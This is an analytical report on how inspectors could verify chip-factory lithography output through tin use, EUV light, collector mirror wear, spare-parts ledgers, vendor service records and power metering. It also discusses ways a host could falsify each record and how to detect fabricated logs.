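A droplet 27 thousandths of a millimetre wide contains about 72 billionths of a gram of tin. If the newest machines use droplets of that size, a source uses about 16 grams an hour, or 136 kilograms in a year of continuous running. Because the mass grows with the cube of the width, droplets 30 thousandths of a millimetre wide, the figure in the 2017 paper, would use 37 per cent more.

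Total tin use also measures only running hours, because the stream never stops. The amount of tin in the catcher is more informative. In *Tin inventory for HVM EUVL sources*, a study from the mid-2000s, Richardson, Takenoshita and Schmid divided the tin supplied into the part that makes light, the part the machine can retrieve, and the part that ends up as waste on the walls. They assumed 9 seconds of exposure in every 36, so three quarters of the tin went unused. For one early design, they calculated that 210 kilograms a year would go in and 157 would come back.

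On a current machine, a full day's supply of tin would be about 370 grams. Nearly all of it would end up in the catcher on an idle day, but only about 150 grams would on a busy day when the laser hit 60 per cent of the droplets. An inspector who weighed the catcher could in principle work out how long the laser had been making light.

The host could defeat this meter by dropping ordinary tin, which is cheap and easy to get, into the catcher. It could also reuse the tin it collects, so a factory's tin purchases need not match its use. *EUV Light Source and Apparatus for EUV Lithography* (Cheng, 2020), a patent application, describes a system that gathers tin from inside the vessel and feeds it back to the droplet generator. The meter would therefore be worth little against a determined host.

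### Measuring the light itself

The EUV light is the quantity most closely linked to production. A wafer with 96 fields of 26 by 33 millimetres needs about 25 joules of it at 30 millijoules per square centimetre, regardless of how many droplets it takes to produce. The number of droplets rises as the collector gets dirty, because the scanner slows its stage to keep the dose correct. A collector at half its original reflectivity would need twice as many droplets for each wafer pass, so a fixed conversion from droplets to wafers would overestimate how many wafers had been printed with an old collector.

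ASML's sources already contain sensors that measure EUV energy for dose control. A signed copy of their signal would show the bursts and wafer changes, as on a DUV scanner. But a separate detector on the laser beam would not work here, because the laser can keep firing without producing EUV light, which would leave no gaps in the detector's signal.

An independent detector would need a view of the plasma. Fomenkov and colleagues mention that the source also emits ultraviolet light between 130 and 400 nanometres, so a sealed detector behind a window in the vessel might count hits without touching ASML's electronics. But tin could coat the window, or the host could cover it. Nobody appears to have published a test of such a meter.

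### The collector as a clock

The collector mirror is more than 660 millimetres across and has dozens of paired layers of molybdenum and silicon, whose thickness sets which wavelength they reflect. Tin from the plasma settles on it. According to *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (2020), spots covered by more than a few nanometres of tin reflect almost nothing. The mirror should therefore reflect less light as the laser hits more droplets.

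Panici and Ruzic (2023), in *Tin Mitigation in EUV Sources*, say the industry treats a collector as worn out when its reflectivity falls to 50 per cent of the original. The table shows how long that takes at the rates ASML has reported, assuming the laser hits 50,000 droplets a second continuously.

| Source | Loss per billion pulses | Pulses to lose half | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3300B | 0.6% | 83 billion | 19 |
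| NXE:3350B | 0.4% | 125 billion | 29 |
| NXE:3400B | 0.15% | 333 billion | 77 |
| Fleet figure from the 2021 talk | 0.05% | 1,000 billion | 231 |

The industry's target for the mirror's life is about a trillion pulses, which Panici and Ruzic say sources of 250 watts have only just begun to reach. At 60,000 pulses a second, that is about 193 days, or about a million passes for a scanner printing 220 wafers an hour. But pulses that miss the droplets make no plasma and should add little tin to the mirror. If the trillion counts only hits, and 60 per cent of pulses hit, the mirror would last about 320 days and 1.7 million passes. Because idling hardly ages the mirror, it is in one respect a better meter than source hours.

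Laboratories can measure the dimming well. *LPP collector mirrors* (Feigl, Perske and colleagues, 2013) reports reflectivity maps of collectors, measured at 3,360 points with PTB, Germany's national metrology institute. *Synchrotron-radiation based EUV metrology at PTB* (Kolbe, Soltwisch and Scholze) describes a newer instrument there for mirrors of up to 150 kilograms. NIST, the American counterpart, adapted its own equipment for collectors 45 centimetres wide and reported an uncertainty of about 0.25 per cent (NIST, 2013). Engineers at LZH, a laser research centre in Hanover, built a reflectometer that needs no particle accelerator, so an inspectorate might have its own.

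The inspector would have to measure each mirror before the factory installed it. In the 2013 work, one fresh coating reflected 44.7 per cent of the light on average and another 39.8 per cent, a difference as large as the wear from about 200 billion pulses at the 2021 rate. The machine can also check the mirror in place, using an image of the light entering the scanner, but the host's computers would handle that image.

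Working out how much a mirror has been used from its loss of reflectivity is much harder than measuring the loss. If a returned mirror has lost 20 per cent, it has seen 400 billion pulses at a wear rate of 0.05 per cent per billion. At 0.04 per cent, a rate Panici and Ruzic also cite, it has seen 500 billion. The difference is about 170,000 passes, or some 8,500 finished wafers if each needs 20 EUV passes. For a 500-watt source they assume 0.08 per cent, which would mean 250 billion pulses. They also reproduce older ASML data in which wear slowed as power rose, because stronger light splits more hydrogen into the reactive atoms that remove tin. An inspector therefore can't safely apply one model's rate to another.

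Two mirrors in identical machines can also differ. Panici and Ruzic distinguish fast tin that comes straight from the plasma, which hydrogen stops fairly well, from tin that collects on the walls and comes off later. The collector faces upwards, so wall tin can drip onto it, and a few bad drips could make a lightly used mirror look heavily used. A drip leaves a dark patch, while the general film should be smoother, so the inspector could use the reflectivity map to find the patches and leave them out of the average.

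Cleaning is the more serious problem because it could help a host hide production. The hydrogen atoms turn tin into a gas that the pumps remove, though some of the gas breaks down and puts its tin back on the mirror. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) reports that collectors need periodic cleaning to stay usable, and describes successful tests of plasma cleaning inside the vacuum vessel. A host could run such a cleaning before each inspection, and it would look like ordinary maintenance.

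Refurbishing a mirror can remove all the wear that shows how much it has been used. Feigl and colleagues renewed the top layers of a worn mirror and recovered 90 per cent of its original reflectivity. When they stripped a mirror and coated it again, its reflectivity was 43.8 per cent, compared with 39.8 per cent when new. A host would find refurbishment much harder than cleaning, because the layers have to be accurate to about 0.015 nanometres over the whole mirror. A country that could do that could probably make its own collectors.

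Cleaning may not remove everything, because fast tin ions can lodge in the mirror's layers or knock material out of them, and hydrogen does not repair that damage. A laboratory might find more embedded tin in a mirror than the reported number of pulses could explain. But nobody appears to have published a scale relating this damage to the number of pulses, and ASML would have to supply mirrors of known age to make one.

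### Who could falsify each meter

| Meter | Where the reading comes from | What the host could do |
|---|---|---|
| Source hours, droplets | Controller software | Edit the count or reset it |
| Laser shots | Laser controller, or a separate detector on the beam | Edit the controller's count, or cover the detector |
| EUV light | Energy sensor in the source | Feed a false signal to the recorder, or shade the sensor |
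| Tin | Scales and purchase records | Add or reuse tin |
| Collector reflectivity | Laboratory test of a removed mirror | Clean, recoat or swap the mirror |

The controller's counts are as easy to edit as a DUV laser's, so they are weak evidence unless they match another meter's readings. Falsifying the light reading takes access to the hardware, and the host would have to alter only the recorder's copy. The collector mirror is the only one of these that the inspector can take away and examine without relying on anything in the factory. The host could still use a second collector for undeclared work, and the inspector could catch this only by tracking every mirror the vendor supplies.

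The light sensor and the mirror have different errors, so they are useful together. The sensor can show individual passes but a host might deceive it, while the mirror gives only a rough total over several months. If the sensor had recorded 200 billion hits and the mirror had lost 30 per cent, the loss would imply about 600 billion hits at the 2021 rate. Even at 0.08 per cent per billion hits it would imply 375 billion, so the host would have to explain the gap by drips or some other fault that the laboratory could look for. A mirror that looked too clean for its recorded hits would be much weaker evidence, because an honest operator's cleaning has the same effect.

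A machine that makes EUV light without tin droplets would need its own meters and reference measurements. Van Gerven names three companies, Substrate, Tau Systems and XLight, that are pursuing other ways to make EUV light.

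## Service visits and spare parts as evidence

Scanners wear out parts as they work, and most replacements come from a few vendors who know what they shipped and when. The host can't edit records that a vendor keeps in California or Japan. An inspector could therefore compare the parts delivered to a factory with the pulses it reported, and might find hidden production without trusting anything inside the building. This works only while the host needs the vendors, and a bill before the US Congress in December 2026 could end that dependence.

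### What wears out and who replaces it

A modern DUV laser has one discharge chamber, the oscillator, that makes a weak, pure pulse and another, the amplifier, that strengthens it. Both chambers wear as the laser fires, as do the mirrors, the line-narrowing module and the monitor module that measures the light. On the GT61A, the mirrors last 12 billion pulses, the oscillator chamber 20 billion and the amplifier chamber 30 billion. Gigaphoton's *ArF Light Source targets immersion lithography tools* (2006) gives the monitor module 30 billion as well.

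The parts to track in an EUV source are the droplet generator and the collector. If engineers replaced the generator about every 700 hours, a source that ran all year would use 12 or 13 generators, and one that ran for 3,500 hours would use five. A count of generators would therefore indicate only how long the source ran, so the collector is better evidence of production.

According to Cymer's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2011, the company made its lasers and most of the replacement parts in San Diego, refurbished parts in South Korea and had a service office in China. It supported chipmakers directly as well as through the scanner makers. A chamber sent to a Shanghai factory would have left a build record in California and an export record with US customs. If it went to South Korea for refurbishment, it would have left an import record there too. Cymer may have changed these routes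 since, but parts that cross borders still leave records in countries the host doesn't control.

A service visit would normally produce an order, an invoice and an engineer's report with serial numbers and counter readings. For lasers on an OnPulse contract, Cymer would also have remote monitoring data. The engineer's report is the weakest of these records, because the engineer writes it inside the factory. The vendor's examination of a used chamber in its own workshop would be the strongest evidence.

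A vendor that charges by the pulse could use these records to catch a factory that paid for 24 billion pulses a year but wore out chambers at the rate expected for 48 billion.

### A parts ledger

The inspector could keep a ledger of every part that wears. The invented example below follows the amplifier chambers of one laser, which the host says fires 24 billion pulses (Bp) a year. Each reading is the total on the laser's pulse counter.

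| Serial number | Date fitted | Reading at fitting | Date removed | Condition on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1041 | 1 January 2027 | 60 Bp | 15 August 2027 | Electrodes as worn as after about 30 Bp |
| A-1187 | 15 August 2027 | 75 Bp | 1 April 2028 | Host did not return it |
| A-1302 | 1 April 2028 | 90 Bp | Still in use | |

At 24 Bp a year, a chamber with a life of 30 Bp should last 15 months, but this host replaced its chambers every seven and a half months. Over 15 months the counter advanced by the declared 30 Bp, while the laser used two chambers, which could have fired 60 Bp in total. Either the host discarded chambers with half their life left, or 30 Bp are missing from the record. The missing pulses would amount to 24 Bp a year, enough for about 770,000 passes, or 9,700 finished wafers at 80 passes each.

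The condition of the returned chamber helps decide between the two explanations. The counter recorded 15 Bp for A-1041, but its electrodes look worn from twice that many pulses. The inspector can't make this comparison for A-1187, because the host kept it. An agreement could treat every unreturned chamber as fully worn, which would give an honest host a reason to send old chambers back.

Factories also have innocent reasons to replace parts early. Cymer combines several replacements in one visit so that the scanner stops less often. With Gigaphoton's 2006 intervals, replacing each part on time would mean stopping the laser eight times in 60 Bp. A visit every 10 Bp would cut this to six, but the engineers would discard each set of mirrors with a sixth of its life left. An inspector who multiplied the six sets by the 12 Bp interval would estimate 72 Bp instead of 60.

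The laser's parts wear out at different rates, so the inspector can check the number used of each part against the others. Over 60 billion pulses, a laser should use three oscillator chambers, two amplifier chambers and five or six sets of mirrors. A host that secretly obtained extra amplifier chambers would still order too many of the other parts for the number of amplifier chambers on record, unless it had a secret source for those parts as well.

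The ledger also needs the model of each part, because an inspector who mistook a 40 Bp chamber for a 30 Bp one would miss a quarter of the laser's pulses. Refurbished parts need care too, because Gigaphoton recycles chambers and the same one could enter the ledger several times, perhaps with a different lifetime each time.

Even an accurate ledger would miss small frauds. One 30 Bp chamber lasts for about 970,000 passes, or 12,000 finished wafers. A host that hid an extra tenth of a busy scanner's production would take about six years to use up one extra chamber. Across 20 scanners, the same fraud would use about three extra chambers a year beyond the usual 32, and a few early failures could explain the difference.

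### Ways round the ledger

A host could **stockpile parts** before an agreement began. To hide 24 Bp a year on each of 20 scanners for five years, it would need 80 amplifier chambers, 120 oscillator chambers and 200 sets of mirrors at the 2006 lifetimes. If chambers lasted 70 Bp, about 34 amplifier chambers would be enough. The inspector could look for a stockpile by comparing the vendor's earlier shipments with the pulses its customers had fired, then ask to count and seal any surplus.

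According to the American Enterprise Institute analysis, China is already stockpiling and refurbishing immersion scanners. This evidence is about whole machines, but a spare scanner is also a source of spare parts. Buying restricted components through other countries is also a real risk, according to the analysis, and US export officials already deal with this kind of evasion. The analysis gives no quantities.

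**Moving parts between scanners** would make the ledger for one machine unreliable, but it can't change the total for the factory. If the records show 24 Bp a year for each of 20 scanners, the factory should use 16 amplifier chambers a year. If 32 arrive, about 480 Bp are missing from the records, wherever the host fitted the chambers. The total would also help to expose an undeclared scanner that took parts from the declared supply. Vendors see the serial numbers when they service lasers, so they are best placed to know how often factories move parts for ordinary reasons.

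A local workshop could also refurbish worn chambers without telling the vendor, so each chamber would last longer than the ledger assumed. The vendor could limit this by supplying a new chamber only in exchange for the old one, and checking returned chambers for electrodes it didn't make.

The host could also use **domestically made replacements**. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* suggests that the Chinese company Beijing RSLaser could replace a scanner's light source. It also says unauthorised parts vendors are "rampant" in the semiconductor industry, typically because someone leaks them a design. It gives no figures and is discussing chipmaking tools in general, so it doesn't show how many laser chambers come from such vendors.

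A surplus of vendor parts is therefore good evidence of hidden production. But a balanced ledger is weak evidence of honesty, because a host that makes its own chambers could order exactly the right number from the vendor and use its own for everything else. The inspector could open randomly chosen lasers and look for chambers that aren't on the vendor's list, though the host might refit the vendor's chambers before a visit.

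### Vendor engineers as witnesses

ASML keeps full-time staff at some customers' fabs, and they presumably know how busy the scanners are. According to ChinaTalk, ASML hires most of its field engineers in China locally, and the industry often uses subcontractors, which would be Chinese companies. Some specialists travel from the Netherlands for particular jobs. The local engineers live under the host's laws and may have family in the country, so a host could press them to record a false serial number or understate a reading. ChinaTalk describes conditions that would make such pressure easy but reports no cases of it.

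An inspector should therefore avoid relying on what any one engineer chooses to report. The vendor could require the same report after every visit, with photographs of the serial numbers and the counter, sent straight to its servers abroad. Filing a routine report would put an engineer in less danger than having to decide whether to raise an alarm. The vendor could then compare each report with the remote monitoring data and with the wear on the returned electrodes, which an engineer could not falsify even if frightened into filing a false report.

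ASML might be slow to report a good customer because it has a financial interest in keeping one. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the division that services installed machines brought in about €3.29 billion of the company's €11.66 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026. China is expected to provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue for the year. After the dispute of June 2026, Washington would probably want the shipping records themselves as well as ASML's summary of them.

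China could also penalize vendors for cooperating. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), China adopted decrees this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. Handing over service records under an agreement that China had signed should be safer, but a vendor would want written assurance of that.

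### Servicing in China and the MATCH Act

American toolmakers can't service equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. The MATCH Act, which members of Congress from both parties introduced in April 2026, would close this gap. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to match American controls. After that, the United States would impose its own controls on their machines, on the grounds that the machines contain American technology.

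The US House of Representatives' March draft of the *MATCH Act* (2026) sought to require licences for servicing at listed factories, "with a licensing policy of denial". The engineer @lithos_graphein said only the Senate's version banned servicing, but ChinaTalk considers the two versions identical in substance and says the Senate's puts more weight on positive incentives for allies. The accounts may differ because of later edits to the bill. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that pushback from allies and US technology companies led lawmakers to remove some restrictions, but a countrywide limit on ASML's immersion scanners stayed.

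The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. It also reports that negotiators had softened the servicing rules, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than being banned from doing so. This is one report in a small outlet, and the bill's final text may differ. The March draft also required a licence, so the practical change depends on whether officials would still have to refuse licences.

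In *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, a Taiwanese report of 5 December, 葉 (2026) expects a final vote on the MATCH Act before the year-end recess. The Dutch government calls the bill unacceptable, and its trade minister has said the Netherlands will formally ask Washington not to enforce it if it passes. Some observers think Washington might grant servicing licences anyway, because a large fall in Chinese chip output could raise prices worldwide.

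Supporters of a ban on servicing expect it to cut production. According to the American Enterprise Institute analysis, immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML, and China's fleet could run indefinitely with this help. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think the machines would stop working within a year without that help.

Opponents expect local engineers to take over. ChinaTalk points out that the people who service ASML's machines in China would still be there after ASML left, and could probably earn more. In its view, parts would be harder to replace than people, and nobody knows how the shortage would play out. According to IO+, other critics share @lithos_graphein's worry that Chinese firms could take the scanners apart.

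The two sides also disagree about what would speed up the work of China's own toolmakers. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said the act would speed it up, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese state media article that cites Reuters. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) argues instead that continued servicing speeds it up. ASML would lose sales under the act, but that doesn't make Dassen's prediction wrong.

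A partly effective ban would be the worst result for an inspector. Local engineers would keep most of the scanners running on a mixture of old, smuggled and home-made parts, and the vendor could no longer estimate production. A ban that stopped the scanners would leave little production to count. ChinaTalk's account makes a partly effective ban look more likely, at least for the first few years.

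A licensing system could instead strengthen the ledger. The US government could allow a visit only if the factory returned its old parts and the vendor filed the readings. Each application would name the factory, the machine and the parts, creating another record outside the host's control. But China would know that the US government learned from every repair, and might prefer to forgo them.

### What remains if the vendor leaves

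The vendor would still have its list of the parts it shipped to each customer and the counter readings from its last visit. The inspector could use these records as a baseline for a later agreement, but they would not cover production after the vendor left.

The parts already in the machines would limit output for a while. The consultancy CTS estimates that Chinese plants hold 343 of ASML's immersion scanners. If these had 30 Bp amplifier chambers that were half worn on average, they could fire about 5,100 Bp more, enough for roughly 2 million finished wafers at 80 passes each. With 70 Bp chambers, the figure would be nearly 5 million. A busy scanner would wear out a half-worn 30 Bp chamber in about four months. If it was still running at full speed two years later, the host must have found other chambers, though the inspector would not know how many.

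Export records from third countries and seizures of smuggled chambers would give some clues about the new supply. Any sealed detector the inspectors had installed beforehand could keep counting pulses without the vendor's help, as long as the host still let inspectors in to check its seals.

The last service visits would therefore matter a great deal. Before leaving, the engineers could photograph the counters, record the model and serial number of every part that wears out, and list the spares in the storeroom. The vendor could publish a hash of these records the same day.

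## Measuring power and cooling from outside the machine

A factory must supply a scanner with electricity and carry away its heat even if the vendor has stopped servicing the machine. Both pass through the factory's cables and pipes, so an inspector could meter them without opening the scanner or needing the vendor's help. The readings would give a rough estimate of running hours. The accuracy of this estimate depends mainly on how much power the machine uses when idle, which vendors rarely publish and which new energy-saving modes are changing.

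### Where the meters would sit

A power meter calculates power from current and voltage. To measure current, a technician clips a current transformer, a ring that senses the magnetic field, around each of the three supply wires without cutting them. Thin leads connected to the wires' terminals measure the voltage.

A power meter could go on the scanner's supply cable, but on an EUV machine a better place may be the cabinet of the carbon dioxide laser that drives the light source. Fomenkov and colleagues explain that factories usually install this laser in the sub-fab, the service floor below the cleanroom, with its own radio-frequency generators and heat exchangers. Metering the laser alone would leave out much of the constant power draw from the rest of the machine. Semiconductor Engineering's *Saving Energy In The Fab* describes a finding by Matthew Branham, a student at MIT, that most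 support components in chip factories run whether or not the tool is processing wafers.

A meter on the whole factory would be too coarse to show reliably when one scanner paused. Van Gerven's *Shining brighter* (2025) attributes only 10 per cent of a fab's electricity use to EUV scanners, and cites an estimate by the consultancy TechInsights of up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year for each one. On those figures, a factory with 20 EUV scanners would draw about 230 megawatts. If one scanner paused and its power fell by 400 kilowatts, the total would fall by less than 0.2 per cent.

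The cooling water gives a second reading, because nearly all the electricity ends up as heat. The inspector could strap an ultrasonic flow meter to the outside of a pipe and put temperature sensors on the pipes going in and out. A litre of water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms, so:

heat in kilowatts = litres a second × 4.2 × temperature rise

Removing 1,000 kW of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 24 litres a second. An error of 0.1°C in the measured temperature rise would change the calculated heat by 10 kW. Measuring the flow alone would reveal little about whether the scanner is running, since the water probably keeps moving when it is idle. ASML (2025) notes that a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter in work this precise. Heat also reaches the water slowly, so cooling measurements might reveal hours of operation but not the processing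 of individual wafers. Nobody appears to have published such measurements from a working scanner.

### How much power scanners use

ASML's annual report for 2025 lists measured power for its machines, and the table shows some of the figures. Dry scanners are DUV machines without a layer of water under the lens.

| Machine | Type | Year measured | Power | Wafers an hour | Energy per wafer pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
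| NXE:3400B | EUV | 2018 | 1,440 kW | 112 | 12.8 kWh |
| NXE:3600D | EUV | 2023 | 1,230 kW | 160 | 7.7 kWh |
| NXE:3800E | EUV | 2025 | 1,260 kW | 230 | 5.5 kWh |
| NXT:1980Fi | DUV immersion | 2023 | 170 kW | 330 | 0.52 kWh |
| NXT:2150 | DUV immersion | 2024 | 170 kW | 310 | 0.55 kWh |
| XT:860N | DUV dry | 2022 | 70 kW | 260 | 0.27 kWh |

An inspector could not directly compare these figures with a meter on the machine's power cable. ASML follows SEMI's S23 standard, which converts cooling and gas flows into equivalent electricity use and adds them to the machine's own electricity use. The cable would therefore carry less power than the table shows. In ASML's *A sustainability mindset* (2024), the engineer Ton van der Net recalls that much of an EUV system's 1.3 megawatts went into cooling it and handling its hydrogen, and that the support facilities took up as much space as the production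 lines.

The TechInsights estimate works out at an average of about 1,160 kW, close to ASML's figures, though it may rest on them.

The table gives one power figure for each machine. It appears to be for full production, since dividing it by the wafers per hour gives the energy per pass. ASML also measures idle and sleep states and surveys customers on how long their machines spend idle, so it could probably tell an inspector what to expect. The best public clues to EUV idle power come from energy-saving programmes. ASML reports that switching off the drive laser for short intervals immediately saves about 400 kW, and that customers have confirmed this. TSMC, working with its suppliers, cut the instantaneous power of its EUV machines by 44 per cent. If both reductions started from 1,260 kW, the machines would still draw about 860 kW and 700 kW respectively.

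An EUV scanner therefore uses a great deal of power even when it prints nothing, so dividing its energy use by 5.5 kWh a pass would greatly overcount its passes. A machine that drew 860 kW for a whole day without printing would appear to have made about 3,750 passes.

### From energy to running hours

The inspector can correct for idle power. Over a month, the energy used is the running power multiplied by the running hours, plus the idle power multiplied by the remaining hours. Rearranging this gives:

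running hours = (energy used − idle power × total hours) ÷ (running power − idle power)

For example, a machine might draw 1,000 kW running and 600 kW idle. If it runs for 400 hours of a 720-hour month, it uses 400,000 kWh running and 192,000 kWh idle, or 592,000 kWh in total. An inspector who knows the two power levels and the monthly total can work out the running hours. Idling all month would use 432,000 kWh (600 kW × 720 hours). Dividing the remaining 160,000 kWh by the 400 kW difference between running and idle power gives 400 hours.

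If the inspector believes the idle power is 610 kW, the calculation becomes (592,000 − 439,200) ÷ 390, or about 392 hours, which is 8 hours too low. At 230 wafers an hour, those 8 hours amount to nearly 1,900 passes, or about 90 finished wafers at 20 EUV passes each.

The error in the estimated running hours equals the idle hours multiplied by the error in idle power, divided by the gap between the running power and the assumed idle power. The error is therefore small for a machine that is nearly always busy, even if the idle figure is poor, and grows as the gap narrows. If a DUV scanner drew 170 kW running and 130 kW idle, which is a guess, the same 10 kW error would hide 107 of its 400 running hours. Metering the laser's own supply would be more useful on a DUV machine, but nobody appears to have published the laser's running and idle power either.

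The inspector should measure both powers on site with the meter that will stay there. If that meter always reads 2 per cent high, or always 5 kW high, the error cancels out because it enters every term of the formula. The meter and the machine must not change afterwards.

Even perfect power and cooling measurements would give only the number of hours the laser ran. The laser may fire while the scanner waits, so 400 hours at 230 wafers an hour gives a maximum of 92,000 passes.

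### Energy-saving modes

Machines change, and chipmakers are trying hard to cut their idle power. SEMI standards define an idle mode and specify how a tool signals its pumps and other sub-fab equipment to use less energy when no wafers are coming. ASML released a sleep mode for the laser's radio-frequency generators in 2024 and plans another that slows or stops the laser's turbines. In September 2025, TSMC began introducing its own system, with controls tied to the factory's automation. The system cuts a machine's power by 44 per cent when active, and TSMC expects it to save 8 per cent of each machine's yearly energy, which implies that the machines would spend roughly 18 per cent of their time in the low-power state. TSMC is considering similar functions for DUV scanners.

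If the inspector keeps using the old idle power, these modes make the running hours look too low. Suppose a new mode cuts the example machine's idle power from 600 kW to 200 kW. The machine still runs for 400 hours but now uses only 464,000 kWh. The formula gives 80 hours with the old idle figure and 400 with the correct one. Once the inspector knows the correct figure, the estimate is also less sensitive to errors in the power figures than before, because the gap between running and idle power has doubled. A 10 kW error in the idle figure now changes the result by only 4 hours.

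A host could exploit this by switching the mode off while the inspector measured idle power and using it afterwards. The safest assumption is the lowest idle power the machine can reach. In the original month, assuming 200 kW when the machine actually idled at 600 kW would give 560 hours instead of 400. That upper limit is loose, but the host could not evade it by idling more efficiently.

A machine may also have several low-power states, which a single monthly energy total cannot distinguish. If a meter logged the power every minute, the inspector could add up the hours spent at each level.

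Some upgrades cut power in every state. Mikroniek (2026), a Dutch engineering journal, summarises ASML's work on recycling hydrogen, which accounts for more than 20 per cent of an EUV system's energy use. Recycling should save half of the power linked to the hydrogen it reuses, perhaps 100 kW. If an upgrade lowered both running and idle power by 100 kW and the inspector used the old figures, 400 running hours would look like 220. DUV machines have the same problem on a smaller scale, since a newer laser chamber can cut power use by about 15 per cent. The inspector would need to measure again after every upgrade.

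### Wafers and fields in the power trace

A faster meter might let the inspector count wafers. At 230 wafers an hour, an EUV scanner finishes a wafer about every 16 seconds. If ASML's "short intervals" with the laser off include wafer changes, the power drawn through the cable would dip by about 400 kW for each wafer. But ASML doesn't say how long the intervals are, and TSMC's link to factory automation suggests longer waits, such as gaps between batches.

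Fields would be harder to see. An EUV laser that keeps firing between fields would draw fairly steady power. A DUV laser pauses, but its 0.05-second bursts span only two and a half cycles of a 50-hertz supply, and its power electronics may smooth them out. The stages might show up more clearly, because the motors have to reverse them for every field, which should take a surge of current each time. Mikroniek gives accelerations of more than 100 metres per second squared for ASML's machines, about ten times the acceleration of a falling object.

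Nobody appears to have shown any of this on a scanner. The closest recent demonstration is on a computer-controlled milling machine. *An Open-Source, Autonomous Platform for High-Resolution Energy Monitoring in Manufacturing* (Selvaraj, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a meter that samples voltage and current up to 32,000 times a second. The meter could distinguish the machine's spindle, its feed motors and the cutting of metal, and it detected changes in feed rate as small as 50 millimetres a minute. Sampling speed is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, but storage might be. At full speed, six channels of 24-bit readings would fill the meter's 4 gigabytes of built-in memory in about two hours, so during a long network failure it would have to save summaries or use a larger card.

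Separating one machine's power use from that of others on the same cable is called non-intrusive load monitoring. Selvaraj and colleagues describe it as well developed for homes but at a comparatively early stage in industry. It relies on only a few appliances switching on or off at any moment. Too many would often switch at once on a cable that feeds a dozen factory tools, so each scanner should have its own meter.

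The traces could also reveal more than a chipmaker wants to share. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) uses the power drawn by a supercomputer's racks to identify which programs are running. A chipmaker could reasonably fear that a detailed trace would expose its doses and scan speeds, and might agree only to a meter that reported hours or wafer counts.

### Cheating the meter

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes power meters as an independent check on how AI data centres use their chips, but lists suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures as unsolved problems. Electricity companies have much longer experience of meter fraud. The classic method is a jumper, a wire that carries current round the meter. On a three-phase supply, disconnecting one voltage lead cuts the reading by a third, and reversing one current transformer makes its phase subtract from the total, so the meter shows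 only a third of the true use. A strong magnet can also make some current transformers read low. A meter that logged each phase separately would expose the wiring tricks, because a large machine normally loads all three phases about equally.

Insiders are a bigger danger. A 2010 FBI bulletin described people in Puerto Rico who charged a fee to reprogram customers' smart meters through the optical port that technicians use. The FBI suspected utility staff and former employees of the meter manufacturer. The host may control the local utility outright, so the inspector would have to own the meter, hold its keys, and seal the meter, its sensors and the cable between them.

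The host could then leave the meter alone and change what flows through it. A dummy load, such as a large heater on the metered cable, could hide a pause in the scanner's work. If the host had moved that work elsewhere or invented exposure records for an idle machine, running a 400 kW heater for 100 hours would use the energy expected from 100 hours of production. A dummy load can't hide extra use, because it can only add to the reading.

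To hide extra use from the meter, the host would need a second power supply. If the host ran the laser from an unmetered cable for 100 of the 400 hours, the meter would miss 40,000 kWh and the formula would give 300 hours. A generator connected on the scanner's side of the meter would have the same effect. A battery on that side could flatten the power trace by charging while the scanner idled and discharging while it ran, but its losses would slightly raise the monthly total.

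A dummy load can hide extra use only if the host runs it while the inspector measures the machine. If a 100 kW heater was on during both measurements and the host then removed it, 400 hours would again look like 220. Shared feeds allow the same fraud without a heater, because the host could connect a few pumps to the scanner's cable for the inspector's visit and move them to another cable the next day. The inspector would need a list of everything on the cable and seals on the panel where someone could add or remove a connection.

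Utilities look for jumpers by comparing what a transformer delivers with the sum of its customers' meters. An inspector could meter the transformer that supplies the lithography area and check that the scanners and other listed equipment account for its output. This would expose a second feed from the same transformer, but not one from elsewhere in the building. Heat from power delivered through a hidden cable would still show up in measurements of the cooling loop, unless the host also built a hidden pipe or warmed the inlet temperature sensor.

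The most direct test for an unmetered second power feed is to switch off the metered supply and see whether anything in the scanner keeps running. A chipmaker would probably allow this only during planned maintenance, which would give it time to disconnect the second feed first.

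## Comparing the records to find fabrication

A signed exposure log, a pulse counter, a parts ledger and a power meter give an inspector four records of the same work. A host that falsifies one has to make the others agree with it. Before comparing them, the inspector can check whether each record is plausible by itself, which takes only a computer and some genuine records from the same machine.

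### Tests inside one record

The simplest test is to look for events that could not have happened. A scanner that prints at most 275 wafers an hour needs about 13 seconds for each, so if a log shows full wafers nine seconds apart, either the log or its clock is wrong. The factory also has to develop, treat and recoat a wafer between layers, so a record of a wafer returning for its next layer after five minutes cannot be accurate.

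Copied data repeats the noise in the original. If a host fills an idle hour with pulse energies from last March, software can find the copy by hashing every run of 100 readings and looking for a hash that occurs twice. A careful forger would add fresh noise to prevent an exact match, but the copy would still correlate with the original. If the new noise is as large as the old and the forger rescales the result, the correlation is about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. If successive readings vary independently, two unrelated runs of 1,000 seldom have a correlation above 0.1.

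Repeated noise exposed the fraud of Jan Hendrik Schön, a Bell Labs physicist who published a series of remarkable results on tiny transistors around 2000. In 2002 other physicists noticed identical noise in his graphs of supposedly different experiments. A committee appointed by Bell Labs examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. It also found data more precise than real measurements could have been, and curves that came from formulas. *A Theoretical Analysis of Detecting Large Model-Generated Time Series* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites Schön's forgeries as an example of what new AI models could make easier.

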